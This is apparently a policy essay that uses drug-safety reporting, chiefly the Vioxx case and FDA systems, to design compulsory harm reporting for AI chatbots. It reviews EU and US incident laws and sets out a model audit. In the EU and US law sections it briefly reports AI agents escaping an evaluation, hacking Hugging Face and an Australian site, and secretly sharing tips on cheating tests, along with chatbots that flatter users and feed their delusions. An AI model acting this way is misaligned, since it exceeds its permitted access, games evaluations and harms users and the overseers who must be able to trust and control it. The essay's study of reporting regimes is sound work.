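The rate of under-reporting also changes with publicity, so even a trend in the reports can mislead. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) examined the 2,422 reports of heart attacks among Vioxx users that the World Health Organization's database held by the end of 2010. About 93% of the heart attacks had happened before Vioxx left the market in September 2004, but people reported them only after the warnings and the publicity. A graph of the reports by the date they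 arrived would therefore wrongly suggest that the heart attacks began after people stopped taking the drug. Patadia and colleagues suspect that lawyers encouraged some of the late reports.

The FDA acknowledges "many instances" of duplicate reports in its database but gives no number. If a patient's doctor, pharmacist and daughter all report the same liver failure and no one matches the reports, that one patient meets the three-report minimum for a signal.

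### How Sentinel adds denominators

To calculate a rate of harm, the FDA needs to know how many people took a drug and what happened to all of them, including those whose cases nobody reported. It created the Sentinel system for this purpose in 2008, and the Center for Humane Technology offers it as an example for chatbot data. By 2016, Sentinel covered the medical and pharmacy claims of 178 million health plan members.

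Suppose the FDA asks insurers about everyone who started a new painkiller or an old one last year. Within 12 months, 600 of the 200,000 people who started the new drug had a heart attack (0.3%), compared with 450 of the 300,000 who started the old one (0.15%). The risk with the new drug therefore looks twice as high. Hospitals already record heart attacks to treat patients and send bills, so no doctor had to suspect the drug or fill in a form.

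The comparison could still mislead if doctors gave the new painkiller to sicker patients. Analysts can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but not for what the records leave out. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* reports that, in an analysis of doctors' written notes, the odds of a heart attack were about twice as high among arthritis patients whose notes mentioned Vioxx. In an analysis of only the diagnosis codes for the same patients, the odds were 1.5 times as high, with a range from 0.87 to 2.67, which is consistent with either a large added risk or none.

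### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, in the United States in May 1999. It was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. More than 80 million people eventually took it.

The first strong evidence of danger came from Merck's own trial, VIGOR. It compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Patients on Vioxx had roughly half the rate of serious stomach and gut damage, but 0.5% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

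No group took a placebo, so the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The trial's researchers favoured the second explanation. For that to be true, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, a far bigger effect than aspirin has. Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, had acknowledged in an internal email in March 2000 that the heart problems were real, but the public didn't learn of the email until after Merck withdrew Vioxx.

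Merck had given the FDA the trial results by June 2000, and in February 2001 the agency prepared two reports on possible heart problems with the drug. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the FDA to demand further safety trials, but it asked only for precautions on the label. These appeared in April 2002.

Doctors who relied on medical journals knew less than the FDA did. Published reports of the main trials left out some heart attacks and deaths, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. One of these trials was ADVANTAGE. The first author of its published report, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and had written the first draft. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes him saying he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me". Heinley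 (2006), writing on Merck's behalf in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false".

Another Merck trial, APPROVe, settled the question because it compared Vioxx with a placebo. It was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. After 18 months, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on the placebo, an excess of 16 for every 1,000 patients. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Karha and Topol (2004), in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, called this the largest withdrawal of a prescription drug in history.

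Estimates of the damage vary widely.

| Where | Estimated extra harm | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to 120,000 heart problems, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal | Graham and colleagues, as cited in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* |
| United States | About 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths | *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* |
| Worldwide | 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes | Moslemzadeh and colleagues |

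The worldwide figure in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) is probably much too high. It applies the excess in the trial to all 80 million users, many of whom took Vioxx for far less time than the trial patients.

In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the about 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, without admitting fault. The settlement equaled roughly two years of the drug's peak sales. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay another $950 million to resolve government claims about how it had marketed the drug.

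### What compulsory reporting missed

In the World Health Organization's database, reports linking Vioxx to heart attacks first crossed the usual threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2004, just after the drug was withdrawn. Patadia and colleagues searched for only a few narrow diagnostic terms, so a broader search might have found a signal sooner. Still, a clinical trial led to the withdrawal, rather than these reports.

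Doctors report a reaction when they suspect a drug caused it, and they had little reason to suspect a drug when an elderly patient with arthritis had a heart attack. Suppose a million such patients would normally have 10,000 heart attacks in a year, and a drug adds 5,000. No single doctor would see enough cases to notice the increase. Four cases were enough to raise suspicion about Zyvox because the bone marrow condition was so unusual.

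The reporting rule made this worse by focusing on new kinds of reaction. Once a drug's label mentions heart attacks, they generally stop counting as "unexpected", so the company can leave further cases for its next periodic report. The 1985 version of the rule had also required a quick report when a known serious reaction became significantly more frequent, for example relative to the drug's total prescriptions, but the FDA dropped that requirement in 1997, two years before it approved Vioxx.

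Health records would probably have revealed the danger much earlier. In European records covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found a heart attack rate 4.5 times as high during Vioxx use by the third quarter of 2000. They didn't adjust for differences between patients, and analysts at the time would have waited six months or a year for the data. Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing each British patient's Vioxx use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. The link was clear within two years of Vioxx's launch.

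Both teams knew which drug and which harm to look for. An analyst in 2001 would have had to pick this drug and harm out of thousands of pairs, many of them false alarms. But the VIGOR trial had already suggested this link, and the analyst could have quickly checked the records to test the convenient theory about naproxen.

### What would carry over to AI products

Much of the legal design could apply to chatbots with few changes. Companies could report signs of harm without determining the cause or admitting fault. They could have short deadlines for serious new problems and report the rest at regular intervals. The proportional reporting ratio would work too, if all developers used the same categories. It would probably be best at detecting new and unusual harms, such as a strange delusion that keeps appearing among users of one chatbot. Suicides linked to chatbots would be harder to detect,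 for the same reason that heart attacks linked to medicines were.

Requiring a separate report on every user in distress would soon be unmanageable. A drug company usually learns of a reaction because someone tells it, but an AI developer can search its own records for signs of harm. At the rate OpenAI reported in October 2025, 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. A weekly report on each would come to 62 million reports a year, about ten times what the FDA receives for all the products it regulates. Developers would need to report totals for common signs of harm and file individual reports only for the most serious cases.

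Chatbots also have no prescribers. A doctor who reports a reaction has examined the patient and doesn't work for the manufacturer. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist didn't know about the thoughts she was sharing with ChatGPT, so the therapist had nothing to report. Users and families could report some of the harm, as members of the public already send 48% of the FDA's drug reports. But a person whose chatbot has convinced him that he is being followed is unlikely to report the chatbot.

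The FDA's power to enforce reporting depends on its power over sales. It approves a drug before anyone can buy it, and can withdraw the approval if the company stops reporting. American chatbot developers don't need approval to sell their products, so a reporting law would have to rely on fines or some other penalty. Chatbots also lack an approved label listing the known risks, which is the basis for separating unexpected reactions from expected ones under the drug rule.

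Vioxx did not change between 1999 and 2004, so evidence could build up over five years. But OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to ChatGPT within days, and a model may no longer be in use long before two years of health records accumulate. Reports would therefore have to identify the exact version and settings, and analysts would have to finish their work within weeks. However, a developer can correct a chatbot for everyone at once, whereas Merck could only warn patients or stop selling the drug.

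The FDA's Sentinel system works because a pharmacy records the prescription and a hospital records the heart attack. Hospitals don't routinely record which chatbot a patient uses, and many of the harms, such as a lost friendship or a growing dependence on the chatbot, are never diagnosed. AI developers know how many people use their products, a figure missing from the FDA's reports of harm from medicines, but they don't have users' medical outcomes.

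## Laws and proposals that would make AI developers report harm

In July 2025 only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires it too, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. Like the drug rules, most of these laws require companies to report individual serious incidents to officials, but without a public database, the public does not see the reports. No law yet requires developers to publish how often their chatbots harm people.

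These are the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing |
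| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority | Set by each country | Nothing |
| EU Digital Services Act | Running a very large platform or search engine | Risk assessment every year | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover | Edited assessments and audits |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State emergency office | $1 million per violation | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
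| California SB 243 | Running a companion chatbot | Every year from July 2027 | State suicide prevention office | Private lawsuits, for at least $1,000 per violation | Number of crisis referrals |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New state AI office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No individual reports |

### The European Union

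Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count, as does "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies find these terms vague. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) objects that the threshold is too high because it misses gradual or reversible failures.

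Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article doesn't specify a number of days, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, says that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied. Companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, still have to obey Article 55.

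The phrase "indirectly leads to" could cover the suicide of a chatbot user, which makes the European reporting trigger much broader than the American ones. But the reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer has reported a suicide.

The first test of Article 55 came in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an evaluation and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the hack, because it caused no death, serious damage or lasting disruption. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*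 (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this hack, but that the Act may not cover future ones.

OpenAI also sent the Commission a report on the German wiki incident, in which its agents used a neglected website to swap tips on cheating in tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the Commission confirmed it had received the report only after journalists broke the story, and wouldn't say when it had arrived. The public may therefore depend on leaks to learn about an incident even when the developer has reported it.

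Article 73 creates a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission prepared draft guidance and a reporting form, expecting the duty to begin in August 2026. But in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices.

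Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed rules as sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the EU didn't formally postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until they take effect. Even then, it won't cover most ordinary chatbots.

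The Digital Services Act also applies to some chatbots. The Commission can give a special designation to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, designated services must assess the serious risks they create, including risks to mental health, and pay for an independent audit. They must publish the assessment and the audit report with confidential parts removed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes the risk assessments the "first point of entry" for checking an AI system that is a designated service or is built into one. Such systems include the AI answers in Google Search and the assistants inside Facebook and X.

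A company can write such an assessment without giving any rate of harm. But the Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from these services, so an outside team could ask for the figures a company left out.

### American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois' SB 315 sets the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York's law. Fischer and Presta note that all three states define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way, and that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition.

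Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains how narrow that definition is. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack that an AI carries out alone. A single death or injury counts only if the developer lost control of the model or someone stole it.

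These laws therefore miss nearly all the harm in the lawsuits against OpenAI. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, far fewer than 50, and nobody alleges that OpenAI had lost control of ChatGPT. Adam Raine's death wouldn't count either. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, California officials decided that even the Hugging Face hack didn't qualify.

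OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the European code, has the same gap. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, the manipulation of public opinion and loss of control over a model. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide fits none of these categories. OpenAI's staff also decide whether an incident is reportable, so officials may not know about the incidents that staff decide not to report.

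SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, comes closest to requiring a harm statistic. Its definition of a companion chatbot is broad and probably includes ChatGPT. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data.

This count will be hard to interpret. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis and make one referral for each user they detect. The first detects 9,000 and the second 3,000. The better chatbot would report three times as many referrals, and a careless reader would think it three times as dangerous. The count also has no denominator and covers referrals, not people. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so one user who died could add more than 100 referrals to the total.

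### The gaps in American federal and British law

No American federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Existing duties cover narrower subjects, such as child abuse material, stolen personal data, and cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. One bill in Congress would make companies report AI systems' attempts to evade human oversight. In September 2026, six large companies signed a White House accord on controls and audits, but it isn't a law.

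Without a legal deadline, a company can delay reporting harm. After an OpenAI agent broke into a website with Australian health-insurance statistics, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government, then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

Britain has no incident-reporting law specific to AI. Its Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand public transparency reports from the largest online services. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Parliament wrote the Act in 2023 mainly for social media and search engines, and it is poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot.

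### Proposals for wider reporting

In December 2025, more than 40 American attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. They asked the companies to handle such cases like data breaches, by publishing how quickly they detect and respond to them and by notifying exposed users. They also asked the companies to let outside auditors publish findings without company approval. These requests concern harms that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out. The letter had no legal force, but its signers can enforce consumer protection law, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI ten months later.

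In *Governing AI through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues suggest reporting AI incidents on Form 8-K, which American listed companies use to announce important events. Companies must already report a cybersecurity incident on the form within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. AI incident reports on the form would be fast and public, and companies could be liable for false ones. But if the same test applied, a dozen deaths might not qualify at a company as large as Alphabet. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI.

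A standard called double materiality would remove that obstacle by requiring a company to disclose serious harm to other people as well as risks to its own finances. The EU's sustainability reporting rules already work this way, although none of their ten topics is specifically about AI. Supporters of the narrower standard answer that serious harm eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. That argument is less convincing for harms spread thinly across society, which hardly ever appeared in the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

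GovAI proposes extending the incident laws to near misses and to incidents during training and internal use. If a chatbot gives a teenager a method of suicide and she doesn't use it, the developer can learn almost as much from that conversation as from a death. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the worst cases and rules on which data companies must keep. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reports from companies with reports from the public. This system would catch some harms that a developer overlooks or prefers to ignore.

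All these proposals could reveal a new danger, but only a rate published at regular intervals can show whether that danger is growing. The Knight First Amendment Institute has called for chatbot companies to publish transparency reports like those of social media companies. The law would need to prescribe the measures, because if each company chose its own, the reports would have the same faults as Meta's.

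### Whether compulsory publication changes conduct

The best evidence comes from American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform, required mine owners that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law only made them more prominent. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC.

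Injuries fell by 13% relative to the other mines. Citations for safety violations also fell, by 11%. Government inspectors issue these citations, so their decline is evidence that managers weren't just discouraging workers from reporting injuries. Labour productivity dropped by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners changed how their mines worked and lost some productivity as a result.

Publicity has also changed AI products. In 2018 researchers named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii as sellers of facial-analysis software that often misidentified the sex of dark-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the software and found that the three companies' error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The difference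 suggests that being named mattered, although the first study was an outside audit, not a compulsory report.

Evidence on restaurant hygiene grades is less encouraging. Jin and Leslie (2003) credited the grades posted in Los Angeles restaurant windows with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found no clear benefit. They concluded that an earlier salmonella outbreak had made the later figures look good by comparison.

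Publishing statistics on harm can also increase harm. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations, hospitals and surgeons began choosing healthier patients, and sicker patients fared worse. A chatbot company could similarly report fewer dangerous answers by ending every conversation in which a user mentions despair, but some of its loneliest users would then have nowhere to turn. Companies should therefore also report how often they end such conversations.

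### Practical objections

Requiring companies to report what they know can discourage them from finding out more, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. The remedy is to require them to measure harm, using a prescribed sample and method. SB 243 does this only weakly, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't specify which one. Requiring every developer to count its suicidal users would also reduce the legal risk of having a figure, because having one would no longer suggest that a developer was unusually worried.

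As the referral example shows, raw counts make a company look worse when its software detects more people in crisis. A better report would estimate how many people in crisis the software missed and add them to the total. A company would then gain nothing from having poor software, as long as someone checked enough of the conversations it hadn't flagged.

Those checks mean that strangers read private conversations. Some users would object even if companies removed names and kept the sample small, and the law could cause harm if it made users afraid to mention suicidal thoughts.

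Smaller companies complain about the cost of reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare them the heaviest duties by setting a revenue threshold. This makes sense for catastrophes that only the most advanced models could cause, but less so for suicide or delusions, because a small companion app may have a much higher rate of users in crisis than a general assistant. A threshold based on the number of users would fit these harms better, and the regulator could give small companies free software for counting cases.

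### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak, and it has already blocked part of one law on harm statistics. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how many posts they had acted against. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to give opinions on politically contested subjects. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirements.

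Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are more lenient towards laws that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. It can be hard to decide whether a harm report meets that test. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit appeals court blocked a Californian requirement that online companies assess in writing how their services might harm children, reasoning that the companies would have to express opinions about what is harmful.

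Two later disputes suggest that courts are less likely to block laws that require companies to report plain facts. In November 2025 the appeals court paused a Californian law that makes companies describe the financial risks they face from climate change, while it considered an appeal. It refused to pause a companion law that makes them report greenhouse gas emissions. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block a law requiring AI developers to summarise their training data, which xAI had challenged as compelled speech.

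A law that asked each developer to define a "harmful answer" and explain its policy would look much like AB 587. A law that supplied the definition and asked only for a number would be easier to defend, especially if it dealt with suicide methods rather than political misinformation. Companies could still argue that grading an answer as dangerous is an opinion. Sending the report to a regulator wouldn't settle the matter either, since AB 587 reports went to the attorney general, who published them.

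### Safe harbours

The best-known safe harbour is in American aviation. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record the violation but will normally waive the fine or suspension. The scheme doesn't protect anyone from punishment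 for accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

An AI version of the system pilots use to report errors could encourage developers to share near misses. Like the pilots' system, it wouldn't produce error rates, because nobody would know how many errors went unreported. The pilots' system also offers little guidance on cases where people are injured, since it excludes accidents and protects pilots from their regulator but doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits.

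American hospitals have much stronger protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes a hospital's analyses of errors confidential when it sends them to a registered safety organisation, and patients' lawyers generally can't use them. An injured patient can get her medical records, but usually not the hospital's study of what went wrong or its count of similar cases.

This privilege can keep important evidence from patients. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman with a severe brain injury asked for the hospital's reports on earlier incidents. The hospital claimed that the federal law protected many of them. Florida's supreme court ruled for the family, largely because the state's constitution gives patients a right to such records. The family would have had a weaker case in a state without that right.

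The same privilege for chatbots would have hidden the companion app's January count from the parents in the earlier example, depriving them of their best evidence that the company knew about suicidal users and did nothing. The privilege might still save lives if it led companies to make counts they would otherwise avoid, but it would deny evidence to people who had already been hurt.

Some proposals accept that drawback. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they report in good faith, which wouldn't take evidence away from anyone. The Commission's form for Article 55 reports offers much less protection.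 Like the American drug rule, it states only that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

### A model report

The specification below is for one harm, suicidal crisis, in one chatbot. Fraud and delusions would need their own definitions.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and the share of those users who received a dangerous answer. The regulator defines both. |
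| Denominator | Accounts active in the country that week. The company publishes the number and gives separate figures for under-18s. |
| Method | Standard software checks a random sample of accounts. Clinicians then read some of the flagged and unflagged conversations. |
| Audit | An independent auditor draws the sample, grades a tenth of the conversations again and checks that the company excluded no type of chat. |
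| Timing | Twice a year, within 60 days. The auditor picks the week at random after the period ends. |
| Publication | The regulator publishes every company's results on the same day, with error margins and the number of users cut off. |

No company suffers for going first, because all companies publish at the same time. The auditor doesn't pick the week until it is over, so a company can't prepare for it or choose a quiet one.

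Suppose a chatbot has 50 million active accounts in the chosen week, and the auditor samples one million of them.

| Accounts in the sample | Number | Accounts read | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Nearly flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| All others | 988,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 620 | 1,400 |

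The estimated rate is 1,400 in a million, or 0.14%, which would be 70,000 people across all 50 million accounts. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.13% and 0.15%. A check of 30,000 of the other 988,000 accounts found no cases, but the full 988,000 could still include about 100, which would add 0.01 percentage points to the rate.

Clinicians also grade the answers that the 620 people received. If 30 of the 600 flagged users got a dangerous answer (5%) and 4 of the 20 nearly flagged ones did (20%), the estimated totals are about 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second, or 100 of the 1,400. The company would report that about 7% of users in crisis received a dangerous answer, or 5,000 people that week. If it had graded only flagged conversations, it would have reported 5%. The estimate is rough because it relies heavily on 4 cases, so the true share could easily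 be 5% or 10%.

If two clinicians each spend 15 minutes on every one of the 2,000 difficult accounts, and one clinician spends 3 minutes on each of the other 30,000, the work takes 2,500 hours. At $150 an hour, each report would cost $375,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would ruin a companion app with 20,000 users. Such an app could instead run the standard software and have clinicians read only the flagged accounts. The full review would also reduce privacy, because clinicians would read the conversations of about one user in 1,600. Checking the 30,000 accounts once a year instead of twice would reduce both the expense and the loss of privacy.

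Legal protection should cover the report but not the facts behind it. If a company acted on the figures it reported, plaintiffs couldn't use them to claim punitive damages or to argue that its chatbot caused a particular death. Conversation logs, internal emails and all other analyses would remain open to discovery. A company that withheld data or missed a deadline would lose the protection.

The parents in the companion app case could then still obtain everything the chatbot told their son, and any email in which a manager dismissed a warning. They could also cite the published rate to show that his death was foreseeable. Stopping the jury from hearing the rate for that purpose would achieve little, because newspapers would already have printed it.
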